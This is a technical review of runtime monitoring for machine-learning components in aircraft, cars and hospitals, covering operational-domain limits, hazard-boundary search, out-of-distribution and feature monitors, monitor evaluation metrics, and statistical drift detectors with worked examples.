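*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes a monitor for an uncrewed aircraft that taxies along a runway by camera. The monitor reads its signals once a second and tolerates short violations, since it would otherwise raise too many false alarms. For example, an aircraft already near the right edge may keep heading towards it for up to 10 seconds. At 5 metres per second and 5 degrees off course, that would carry it another 4.4 metres towards the edge, so the margin has to allow for the distance travelled during the tolerated time.

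*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a table with a row for each condition, listing its permitted values, unit, expected distribution and sensor. Some conditions have no sensor, and the empty cell lets engineers see the gap during design, while they can still add an instrument.

If they cannot add one, they can infer the condition from something else. He and Schumann use the blur of the camera image to measure fog. Blur also rises when the lens is dirty, which is useful, but the measurement comes from the same camera as the network's input. NHTSA is investigating this weakness in Tesla's monitor. An airport weather report avoids dependence on the camera, though it may be out of date. If no proxy is good enough, the operator can restrict the machine to times and places where the condition does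 not occur, or the developer can extend training and testing to cover it. Omitting the row is risky because, under the convention Werner and colleagues adopt, an unlisted condition counts as harmless, and somebody still has to validate that assumption.

Separate limits also miss unacceptable combinations. Moderate rain and a speed of 30 km/h may each be acceptable, but not together. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance look for these combinations by training decision trees on simulated journeys. An engineer has to review the resulting rules, as their printed examples show. In some light conditions, one rule excludes any car travelling faster than 43.79 km/h, while another admits a car at 60 km/h in dry weather. In heavy rain at high speed, the rules admit visibility below 2,615 metres and exclude better visibility.

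Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the whole region from recorded conditions. Around each record i they place a function αᵢ(c) that equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine these functions as

α(c) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(c)),

so a condition that scores 0.5 for each of two nearby records, and almost nothing for the rest, scores 0.75. A condition belongs to the ODD if α(c) reaches a threshold. The threshold follows from a false-exclusion budget, the share of valid conditions that the designers are willing to reject, which they check on records they held back. If somebody has marked a condition as unacceptable, the method shrinks the nearby functions until it falls outside.

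The resulting region can exclude gaps that a box or any other convex shape would include. But it describes where people collected data, so a dangerous condition that nobody marked stays inside it. The budget also holds only while new conditions resemble the held-back records, so drift can invalidate it.

### Finding the edge by simulation

A component's error does not always make the whole system unsafe. *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes an animal on the road for a pedestrian and stops. The image lies outside M, but no harm results. The hazard boundary therefore separates the combinations of scenario and component output that make the whole system violate a safety requirement from those that do not.

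*Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023), which became part of Sharifi's thesis, presents a search method called MLCSHE. The method generates artificial detector outputs, such as a pedestrian crossing the image from left to right, rather than running a particular detector, and passes them to the rest of the car's software in a simulator. It keeps one population of scenarios and another of artificial outputs, pairs members of the two, simulates each pair and scores how close it is to the hazard boundary. It then recombines and randomly alters the better members to produce the next generation.

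Two nearly identical simulations can end differently, so closeness to the boundary needs a statistical definition. MLCSHE estimates the share of unsafe runs among similar pairs and places the boundary where this share passes a threshold, which was 10 per cent in the experiment. To score a pair, it computes a confidence interval for the share, measures the distance from the threshold to the further end of the interval, and divides that distance by 0.9. Lower scores are better. An interval from 5 to 15 per cent, for example, gives 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06. A pair with few simulated neighbours has a wide interval and therefore a poor score.

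The tests ran Pylot, open-source driving software, in the CARLA simulator. The car had to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front. In 1,300 simulations per run, MLCSHE found an average of 167 distinct pairs of scenarios and outputs with a score below 0.10. An ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves scenarios and outputs as one population, found 67, and random search found fewer than one. With a stricter cut-off of 0.05, MLCSHE and the genetic algorithm found similar numbers, 40 and 37. At 0.03, only the genetic algorithm found any.

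A score below 0.10 allows an unsafe share from 1 to 19 per cent, so the 167 pairs form a broad band. At the loosest cut-off, 0.20, MLCSHE led by 315 to 94, but a pair can meet that cut-off even if none of its neighbours was unsafe. The safety requirement is also lenient, since a car following 2 metres behind another at 50 km/h would satisfy it. The method's main advantage is that its boundary remains valid when engineers retrain the detector, as long as they do not change the planning and control software.

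SYSAI, the tool that He and Schumann use, runs the actual networks, so engineers must repeat its analysis after retraining. In the taxiing aircraft, a network estimates the distance and angle from the centreline, and a simple controller steers. Each simulated run takes about three minutes. SYSAI chooses the next run using a statistical model fitted to the results so far, and it favours settings near the suspected safety boundary over those that are clearly safe or unsafe.

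In one analysis, SYSAI predicted the aircraft's largest deviation from the centreline for each starting position and heading, and drew the boundary where that deviation reached 40 feet (12 metres). The monitor approximates the safe region with a simple shape, such as an ellipse, which it can check quickly. The shape has to fit inside the boundary, or the monitor will accept unsafe starts. He and Schumann give no error rate for the boundary.

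Another analysis varied the time of day. The developers had trained the network only on images from 9 a.m., yet it did better around noon. After 2 p.m. its success rate fell because the aircraft's shadow appeared on the runway. He and Schumann therefore limit operation to between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. However, the shadow's position also depends on the season and the runway's direction, and the limit allows half an hour of operation after the success rate starts to fall.

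SYSAI also moved a simulated patch of dirt across the lens. One network performed well overall but failed when the dirt covered certain parts of the lens. A second was less accurate overall but less sensitive to dirt, so the system switches to it when a patch appears in one of those places. The whole system's safety envelope can therefore be larger than either network's.

Neither tool can prove anything about the cases it did not simulate. Reachability analysis can, because it calculates a set containing every state the system could enter. The MLCSHE paper warns that this set may be so large that it leaves little or no room for safe operation.

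### System conditions or model inputs

The car industry uses "ODD" for the conditions in which a whole driving system may operate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls these the operational domain and reserves "ODD" for the AI component, as Werner and colleagues point out. The disagreement is therefore partly about terminology and partly about which variables should mark the limit.

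System-level limits use quantities such as position, visibility and time of day. Operators can plan around them, and a simple rule can check them using sensors independent of the model. But these limits can miss changes in the model's input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* added blur, noise and artificial fog to its test images but left the flight data unchanged, so a check of the landing cone could not have detected the changes.

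Input-level limits use properties such as brightness and contrast, which are closer to the causes of a model's errors and help developers select training data. However, these properties do not identify the cause, since fog, dusk and a dirty lens can all lower contrast. Pilots also cannot use the contrast of future images to plan a flight. To connect the two levels, Cappi and colleagues propose projecting the landing cone through the camera's geometry to find where in the image a runway can appear, and translating weather into ranges of brightness and contrast. Experts also list what a detector should rely on, such as the runway's shape and markings, and what it should ignore, such as the colour of nearby fields.

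Werner and colleagues allow the component's ODD to be wider than the system's, which can improve the model's performance. By that reasoning, some of the landing images outside the cone were worth keeping. A detector trained on rolls of up to 12 degrees is better prepared for a roll of 10 degrees than one trained only on rolls of up to 10. Its developers would have to choose and document the extra range, whereas only an audit revealed the out-of-cone images in LARD.

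The levels can also disagree during operation, for example when the weather report is clear but the image is blurred. The cautious rule is to let the component act only when both are within limits, though this causes more unnecessary slowdowns.

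## Monitors that check each input and output

Once engineers set the safety envelope's limits, software has to check them for every decision the AI component makes. A rule check compares the operating conditions with written limits. An OOD check compares the input with the training data. A model check examines what the model computes from that input, in its internal layers or final output. Rule and OOD checks can run before the model, while a model check has to wait for at least part of the computation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, by Mathieu Dario and colleagues, describes running them in that order and discarding the output if any of them rejects it.

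### Rules for the operating conditions

A rule check receives measurements c₁ to cₙ and accepts only if every measurement is within its limits, aᵢ ≤ cᵢ ≤ bᵢ. Dario and colleagues built one for the camera-based landing system. It compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the landing cone. Satellite navigation and inertial sensors could supply these measurements in flight. Engineers don't need access to the model to read such a rule, test it at its limits or verify the code that implements it.

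The check covers only the conditions it measures, so it could not verify the landing specification's requirement for clear daylight. A rule check also does not examine the model's output, so a detector can miss a runway in perfect conditions without breaking any rule.

### Comparing the input with the training data

An OOD check has to measure how unusual an input is. This is awkward with raw images because they contain so many pixel values, so Dario and colleagues reduced each image to four numbers: its brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edge detail. For each number, they fitted a statistical curve to the training images' values and marked off the extremes, for example the outermost 1 per cent. In service, the monitor computes the four numbers for each new image and rejects it if any is extreme.

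Some ordinary images have extreme values too, so each check rejects some of them. If four independent checks each reject 2 per cent of ordinary images, together they reject 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 per cent.

According to a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, simple statistics of this kind are good at catching sensor defects and changes in light or weather but miss subtler changes, such as a new kind of object. An auto-encoder, a neural network that learns to compress the training images into a few numbers and rebuild them, has a better chance of catching these. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so the monitor rejects an input if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. However, two networks trained on the same data can learn different features, so the auto-encoder may accurately rebuild an image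 that the monitored model gets wrong.

When an input consists of a few related measurements, a monitor can score their combination. The Mahalanobis distance of an input x is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the average of the training inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. The monitor rejects x if D(x) exceeds a threshold. Suppose two measurements usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, D is about 2.1. If one is two standard deviations above average and the other two below, D is about 8.9, although neither value is more unusual on its own than before.

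Scholz and colleagues tested this distance and three other OOD scores on a neural network that estimates the rotor angle of an electric motor from currents and voltages, which saves the cost of a position sensor. The network's error should stay within 3 degrees. When the researchers disturbed the signals, the Mahalanobis distance was best at detecting time shifts, a simplified distance at detecting sensor readings scaled up or down, and a histogram-based method at detecting constant offsets. None met the requirements, even on the disturbance it detected best. The scores also missed brief dropouts and frozen readings, but the network tolerated those, so alarms would only have reduced availability. Scholz and colleagues recommend adding plausibility checks elsewhere in the system.

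### Checking the model's own computations

A classifier's last layer produces one number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The simplest model check treats the largest pₖ as the model's confidence and rejects the output if that confidence is below a threshold. This takes almost no extra computing. But softmax only rescales the logits and does not measure how often the model is right. Networks often give wrong answers with high confidence. Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits. Logits of 10, 5 and 5 give a confidence of about 0.99, and so do logits of 2, −3 and −3.

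The energy score keeps that information:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The energy is about −10 in the first example and −2 in the second. Familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits and therefore lower energy, so the monitor rejects an input whose energy is above a threshold. The check fails when a wrong answer also has large logits. Ferreira and colleagues report that scores computed from a model's output have shown promise at recognising unfamiliar inputs but seem to do worse at detecting the model's errors.

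Other checks use earlier layers, whose values are called features. A monitor can compute the Mahalanobis distance for these features, usually with a separate average for each class. That works best if the features of each class form a single rounded cloud. A box-abstraction monitor instead stores ranges of values:

1. Run the model on the training inputs and record the features for each correct output.
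2. Group similar sets of features into clusters.
3. For each cluster, store the smallest and largest value of every feature. These ranges define a box.
4. In service, accept an output if its features all lie inside at least one box, and reject it otherwise.

The last step is fast because it involves only comparisons. However, a box also contains combinations that never occurred in training. A single box covering everything within two standard deviations of the average would accept the odd combination that the Mahalanobis distance detects. More clusters make the boxes tighter, but the monitor then rejects more correct outputs.

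The first step keeps only correct outputs because one stray training example can stretch a whole box. In experiments by Guérin and colleagues, one network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. With such examples left out, a simple box monitor caught an average of 77 per cent of errors, up from 75 per cent, with almost no loss of precision.

Choosing which layer to monitor is difficult. Ferreira and colleagues found that the best layer and method vary by dataset, and that researchers have not agreed on guidelines. A company that buys its AI component from a supplier may not have access to the layers. It could instead run several different models and reject outputs on which they disagree, but that multiplies the computing required and may be too slow for a vehicle.

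Conformal prediction adds a statistical guarantee. Developers take n labelled examples that the model did not train on and score how wrong it was on each, for instance as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct class. They sort the scores in ascending order and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, that is the 90th score. In service, the component outputs every class whose score is no higher than the threshold, and this set has at least a 90 per cent chance of including the right answer, however poor the model is. A poor model produces larger sets, and the monitor can reject any set that does not contain exactly one class. The guarantee assumes that the new input and the held-out examples are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Drift violates this assumption. The 90 per cent is also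 an average over all inputs, so if one input in nine is foggy, the figure could be 95 per cent in clear weather and 50 per cent in fog. The guarantee does not apply to the accepted outputs alone, so more than 10 per cent of them could be wrong.

### Consistency over time and between sensors

A real pedestrian does not vanish from one video frame to the next, so a monitor can look for outputs that change implausibly. A running count is enough to check a rule such as Yang and Wang's, which required a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. Let b(t) be 1 if frame t meets the confidence requirement and 0 if it does not, and let W be the number of frames in the window. The number of good frames in the window is then

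S(t) = S(t − 1) + b(t) − b(t − W),

and the monitor raises an alarm when S(t) falls below 0.9W. At 20 frames per second, with a window of one second, the third poor frame triggers the alarm because only 17 of the last 20 frames are then good.

Yang and Wang's monitor used less than 1 megabyte of memory and less than 0.1 per cent of the processor time the network needed. In one run, a mailbox hid up to 40 per cent of a pedestrian, and the network's confidence dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. The monitor flagged the dip, even though the network never lost the person completely. The check cannot catch a steady mistake, like the "statue" labels in the same tests, or a person the network never detects.

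A different sensor can reveal some of these errors. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that compares a camera network's map of the scene with distances that lidar measures using laser pulses. Another monitor runs an object detector on images from two cameras and treats an object that appears in only one set of results as a possible miss. Motion sensors can help reveal that a camera has lost its calibration, because the road's movement through the image then does not match the vehicle's own movement.

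These comparisons are most useful for checking geometry. Lidar can detect a person-sized object on the road, but it cannot reliably tell a person from a statue. A car could brake for every object regardless of its label, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that this would greatly reduce availability. Sensors can also fail together, such as when fog obscures the view of two cameras mounted side by side.

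### Measuring what a monitor gains and costs

To compare such different monitors, engineers need common measures. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three. They start with two scores for what happens after each prediction. The safety return adds up how safe the machine's later states are, and the mission return adds up its progress with its task. The three measures are averages over the operational design domain:

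- safety gain (SG) = safety return with the monitor − safety return without it
- residual hazard (RH) = safety return with a perfect model − safety return with the monitor
- availability cost (AC) = mission return without the monitor − mission return with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored component. The safety gain can be negative because a needless rejection may create danger, for example by making a car brake sharply on a clear motorway.

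Nobody can calculate these returns exactly for a complex machine in the open world, so researchers simplify. If they treat every wrong output as equally hazardous and every rejection as safe, the measures become simple shares of the n test cases:

SG = wrong outputs rejected / n
RH = wrong outputs accepted / n
AC = correct outputs rejected / n

In this version the safety gain can never be negative, so a monitor can get a good result even if the machine has no safe way to respond to its alarms. The result also applies only to the model and conditions tested. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same three measures for a driving monitor based on fuzzy logic.

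### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used the simplified measures to compare their landing-cone rule, their OOD check on four image properties, and a box monitor on the runway detector's features. The detector, a small version of the widely used YOLOv5 network, had to locate the runway in 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. It was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images, so the hazard without a monitor was 0.202.

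The last two columns of this table follow from the published measures:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 21% | 23% |
| OOD check | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19% | 20% |
| Feature monitor | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 11% | 20% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 41% | 48% |

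With all three monitors, the system rejected 40.8% of the images (9.7% with incorrect outputs and 31.1% with correct ones), so about three in four rejections were of correct outputs.

Together, the three monitors rejected 41 per cent of the images and caught 48 per cent of the errors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors. The rule and OOD checks were barely better than random rejection. Only the feature monitor was clearly better, catching 20 per cent of the errors while rejecting 11 per cent of the images. The detector was still wrong on 18 per cent of the images that all three monitors accepted.

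Dario and colleagues point out that the gains from combining monitors nearly match the sum of their separate gains, and conclude that the monitors complement each other. This is weak evidence, because monitors that rejected images independently and at random would produce much the same pattern. The paper acknowledges that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

Small differences between these figures mean little. Each image contains exactly one runway, and the detector's published recall of 0.781 implies that it missed 21.9 per cent of them, which is more than the stated total of 20.2 per cent. The experiment also evaluated each image separately. During a real approach, the aircraft could briefly rely on its last accepted position, so an isolated false alarm would do little harm. But if the monitor rejects an image because of the airport's appearance, it will probably reject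 the next one too.

The researchers then corrupted the same images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. These are some of the results:

| Corruption | Hazard without monitor | OOD check: SG | OOD check: AC | Feature monitor: SG | Feature monitor: AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Medium defocus blur | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.579 | 0.094 | 0.116 |
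| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Strong noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

The OOD check removed the whole hazard in medium defocus blur and strong noise, but only by rejecting every image. In strong fog, it rejected 95 per cent of the images, although the detector was still right on 71 per cent of them. The main exception was frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. When this blur was at medium strength, the check caught only 16 per cent of the errors, probably because the blur hardly changes the four image properties.

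The feature monitor did poorly. In strong noise it caught 6 per cent of the wrong outputs and rejected 46 per cent of the correct ones. Dario and colleagues explain that a disturbance that disrupts the model also disrupts a monitor relying on the model's features. Another, simpler reason may be that the monitor examines the features of each box the detector draws around a supposed runway, so it may have nothing to examine if the detector finds no runway.

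### The dispute over OOD detection

Guérin and colleagues argue that OOD detection is a poor substitute for error detection, and tested this by simulating a perfect OOD detector. They mixed ordinary test images with unfamiliar ones in 27 ways and used two networks, giving 54 cases. Some of the unfamiliar images showed new classes of object, some had altered brightness or sharpness, and some contained adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes that make a model fail. Because the researchers knew where each image came from, they could work out which of the model's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch.

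With new classes, the perfect OOD detector missed more than 7 per cent of the model's errors in most cases, because the model also made mistakes on familiar images. New classes should suit an OOD detector best, since a model is always wrong about a class it has no label for. With altered images and attacks, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct outputs.

The argument is stronger in service than these figures suggest, because the share of errors a detector catches depends on how many inputs are novel. Suppose a model is wrong on 6 per cent of familiar inputs and on every novel one. A perfect OOD detector catches 94 per cent of the errors if half of all inputs are novel, but only 14 per cent if one input in 100 is novel.

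The measure used also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, and a box monitor was clearly the most cautious when they scored the monitors on the model's errors, but not when they scored them on unfamiliar images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also scores monitors on the model's errors.

Engineers can measure error detection only in conditions for which they have labelled data. The feature monitor was the most efficient of the three on ordinary runway images, but engineers could not have predicted from that result that it would catch so few errors in heavy noise. An OOD check rejects an input because nobody has tested the component on anything similar, which is a reason for caution even if the output turns out to be correct. Dario and colleagues accept the large loss of availability because they expect such conditions to be rare. This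 expectation is reasonable for noise from a failing camera but less so for fog, which is common at some airports.

The two sides largely answer different questions. Where labelled data exist, counting errors is the better way to compare monitors, and Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend including unfamiliar inputs in those tests. Where labelled data don't exist, an OOD check offers some protection, though it can miss a harmful change, as it did with frosted blur. Engineers can also use its rejections to decide what to test next. Once they know that the detector is right on 71 per cent of images in strong fog, they can use that figure, rather than unfamiliarity, to decide whether to allow landings in fog.

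### Counting only the errors that create a hazard

Counting every error can also mislead, because an error does not always make the whole system unsafe, as the work on hazard boundaries showed. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) therefore propose a context-aware monitor that predicts whether the system is about to violate a safety requirement, regardless of whether the component's output is correct.

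One of their test cases is an aircraft that taxies by camera and must stay within 5 metres of the runway's centreline. If d(t) is its distance from the line in metres, the safety metric is

y(t) = |d(t)| − 5,

so a value of zero or more is a violation. A forecasting network receives the recent values of y, the AI component's recent outputs, and conditions such as the time of day and cloud cover. It does not need access to the component's internal layers. For each of the next three seconds, roughly the minimum time a person needs to react, it predicts a range of possible values of y and their probabilities. The monitor then picks a cautious value from that range, for example one that y should exceed only 0.5 per cent of the time. If this value reaches zero at any point in the three seconds, the monitor raises an alarm.

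Sharifi and colleagues trained and tested four forecasting networks on 1,996 simulated taxi runs and on 175 short episodes of a simulated car keeping to its lane. In the results for the best network, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted:

| Requirement | Middle forecast: precision | Middle forecast: recall | Most cautious forecast: precision | Most cautious forecast: recall |
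|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 metres of the centreline | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.924 | 1.000 |
| Aircraft heading within 5 degrees of the centreline | 0.804 | 0.618 | 0.308 | 0.932 |
| Car within 5 metres of the lane's centre | 0.880 | 0.627 | 0.605 | 0.985 |

The cautious forecast missed few violations but raised more false alarms. For the aircraft's heading, about seven in ten of its alarms were false. Only two in ten of the middle forecast's alarms were false, but it missed 38 per cent of the violations. Each forecast took about 2 milliseconds, fast enough for a controller that updates every 10 milliseconds.

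The near-perfect result for the centreline may overstate how well the monitor predicts new violations. In many runs, the aircraft kept following an imaginary line more than 5 metres to one side of the real one. The monitor receives the recent true distances, so it can easily predict that such a violation will continue. Predicting the start of a violation is harder and more useful, but the scores combine the two.

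The true distance must come from a source independent of the camera network, such as satellite positioning, and not every machine has one that is accurate enough. Developers also need many simulated violations to train the forecaster. Because the forecaster is a learned model, a change in the aircraft's tyres or brakes could make its predictions outdated even if the camera network stayed as accurate as before.

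## Detecting slow drift over weeks and months

Engineers need evidence from many cases to notice that a pedestrian detector has begun to miss 4 per cent of people instead of 2 per cent, because checks on single inputs and outputs cannot reveal such a change. The methods they can use depend on whether anyone learns the correct answers, and how soon.

### When correct answers arrive later

Suppose the shuttle's operator pays people to review a random sample of recordings. For each reviewed case t, let xₜ be 1 if the detector was wrong and 0 if it was right. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a score that rises with errors and falls with correct answers:

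Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k).

Here m is the error rate at approval, and k is an allowance, usually half the smallest increase the engineers want to detect. The score starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold h.

With m = 0.02 and k = 0.01, each error adds 0.97 to the score and each correct answer subtracts 0.03. While the error rate stays at 2 per cent, the score tends to fall by 0.01 per case. Without the floor at zero, a good year could push the score so low that months of bad results would go unnoticed. If the error rate rises to 4 per cent, the score tends to rise by 0.01 per case, so it needs roughly h/0.01 labelled cases to reach the threshold, or about 300 for h = 3. This somewhat overestimates the delay, because the floor also cancels some downward steps after the change. If errors are independent of one another, the average delay is nearer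 200 cases.

Chance clusters of errors can also push the score over the threshold. The average run length is the mean number of cases before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and for h = 3 it is about 1,400. A lower h shortens it. With h = 1.5, two errors within about 15 cases trigger an alarm, which happens often at an error rate of 2 per cent. Raising h to 6 increases the average run length to nearly 20,000 cases and the average delay to only a little under 500, which is usually worthwhile for slow drift.

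CUSUM requires engineers to specify the old error rate and the size of the change in advance. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, requires neither. It keeps a window of recent results and splits it into an older and a newer part at many different points. If the average errors of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it reports a change and discards the older part. Because it has to allow for chance differences at every split, it generally needs more cases to detect a change than a well-tuned CUSUM does. After each change, it treats the new error rate as normal, so a safety engineer still has to compare that rate with the one at approval.

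A detector that relies on confirmed outcomes has to wait for those outcomes as well as for enough cases. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four hospital AI systems for 18 to 24 months. Outcomes became known after one to three days for a system predicting transfers to intensive care, but after two to eight weeks for one supporting diagnosis. If a clinic labels 20 cases a day and each diagnosis takes eight weeks to confirm, a CUSUM that needs 200 cases will raise its alarm more than nine weeks after the change. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) describes missing labels as a major obstacle to using ADWIN and other early methods.

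Labels can disappear when an AI component replaces the people who supplied them. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that once software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, hospitals lose their usual audits of discrepancies between readers. Radiologists could instead re-read a random selection of these X-rays. Complaints would be a poor substitute because clinicians report few of the errors that medical devices make.

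### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Engineers can check whether recent inputs resemble earlier ones even without labels. A two-sample test measures the difference between a reference sample and a recent sample, then compares it with the differences that chance alone would produce.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on one number per case, such as an image's brightness. Let F(z) be the share of reference images with brightness z or less, and G(z) the same share among recent images. The test uses the largest gap between them:

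D = max |F(z) − G(z)|, over all values of z.

If 30 per cent of the old images and 45 per cent of the new ones fall below some brightness level, D is at least 0.15. With 500 images in each sample, chance alone produces a D above about 0.086 only 5 per cent of the time, so the test would report a shift.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare many numbers at once, such as all the features in a model's inner layer. It needs a similarity function s(a, b), which is close to 1 for similar cases and close to 0 for very different ones:

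MMD² = average s(old, old) + average s(new, new) − 2 × average s(old, new).

If nothing has changed, an old case resembles a new one as closely as it resembles another old one, so the terms nearly cancel. To find out how large a value chance can produce, the software pools all the cases, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates, repeating this hundreds of times. The p-value is roughly the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the original value.

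An engineer who repeats such a test on fresh data every day at the usual 5 per cent level has a 79 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month without any drift. Dividing the 5 per cent across a year's 365 tests would solve this, but each test would then need a p-value below 0.00014 to raise an alarm and would miss more real changes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adds that these tests need a sample size fixed in advance, although nobody knows then how much data a given shift will take to detect.

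### Tests that stay valid however often engineers look

An anytime-valid test limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole period of use. One such test, the conformal test martingale, works like a gambler who bets that something has changed:

1. Score how wrong the model was on each new labelled case, as in conformal prediction.
2. Compute p, the share of scores, counting the new one, that are at least as large as the new score, with ties broken at random. If all the cases are exchangeable, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.
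3. Multiply the gambler's wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1 and the software chooses it before it computes p.
4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches c times its starting value.

With ε = −1, a p of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a p of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches c times its starting value is then at most 1/c. With c = 100, the risk of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, even if the monitor runs for ever. If drift makes the model's errors so large that p stays near 0.1, the wealth passes 100 times its starting value after 14 cases.

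Limiting the false-alarm risk over a monitor's whole lifetime slows detection somewhat. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure usually raises the alarm sooner, but guarantees only that the average run length before a false alarm is at least c. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference by changing the relation between inputs and answers in three datasets. On medical spending data, the martingale took an average of 115 cases to detect the change with a lifetime false-alarm risk of 1 per cent, while Shiryaev–Roberts took 102 with an average run length of 20,000.

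An earlier method by Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas needed 475 cases at the same lifetime risk. It raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the average error since release exceeds the error at approval by more than a set tolerance. This works for any kind of shift, but a long period of good performance dilutes recent errors. After 10,000 cases at an error rate of 2 per cent, it takes another 10,000 at 4 per cent to raise the running average to 3 per cent. Podkopaev and Ramdas also have a change detector with the weaker guarantee. It was as fast as Shiryaev–Roberts on bicycle-hire data, so the martingale does not always have an advantage.

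The exchangeability assumption is hard to satisfy with data from a vehicle. Consecutive video frames show the same people, so an operator would have to give the test only about one frame per journey. The change from summer to autumn would also break the assumption, even if the detector worked equally well in both. Prinster and colleagues therefore give more weight to old cases whose inputs resemble the new ones. When they changed the mix of people in the medical-spending data without making the predictions less reliable, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm but the weighted one did not. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If both this and the weighted martingale raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the weighted one does, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

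### Estimating performance without labels

Prinster and colleagues give the example of a new microbe that causes severe sepsis in children. Suppose a hospital's model estimates the risk of sepsis from age alone, and the risk for children rises from 1 to 6 per cent. The relationship between age and risk, P(y|x), has changed, but the distribution of patients' ages, P(x), has not, so the model gives the same answers with the same confidence. Everything a monitor can compute from x, including the frozen model's features and outputs, keeps the same distribution. A test on those quantities will raise an alarm no more often than it would without the change, however much data it has. Every method that estimates performance without labels must therefore assume that something has stayed the same.

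One approach is to reweight old labelled cases to match the new inputs. If a detector misses 2 per cent of people in clear weather and 10 per cent in fog, and fog increases from a tenth of journeys to half, engineers can predict that the overall miss rate will rise from 2.8 to 6 per cent. They have to assume that the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), has not changed and that the old data include enough fog.

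Another approach applies when only the class frequencies change, the case that *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) examines. The pneumonia model described earlier recognises 90 per cent of ill patients and clears 90 per cent of healthy ones, so it flags 18 per cent of patients when 10 per cent have pneumonia and 42 per cent when 40 per cent have it. That rise would reveal the epidemic before anybody confirmed a diagnosis. The method assumes that ill and healthy patients look the same to the model as before. If a new scanner made the model flag 37 per cent of healthy patients, the total would also be 42 per cent without any epidemic.

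Engineers can also estimate accuracy from the model's average confidence. This assumes that the model remains calibrated, meaning that answers given with, say, 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. That assumption is doubtful because Kopanitsa found that calibration was often the first thing to deteriorate.

Amoukou and colleagues try to detect only harmful shifts. They train a second model to predict, from the input, how large the first model's error will be. On labelled data, they then choose one threshold for what counts as a large error and another for the predicted error at which the monitor flags a case. At most a fifth of the flags may be wrong. In service, the monitor relies on the inequality

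share of large errors ≥ share of cases flagged − share wrongly flagged in the labelled data.

If the second model flags 18 per cent of new cases, and wrong flags made up 2 per cent of the labelled cases, then at least 16 per cent of the new cases have large errors, minus a margin for sampling error. The monitor raises an alarm when this lower limit is clearly above the original level. The second model can be quite inaccurate, because it only has to separate the worst cases from the rest. But the limit holds only if wrong flags do not become more common in service. A second model that receives only inputs also cannot respond to the new microbe.

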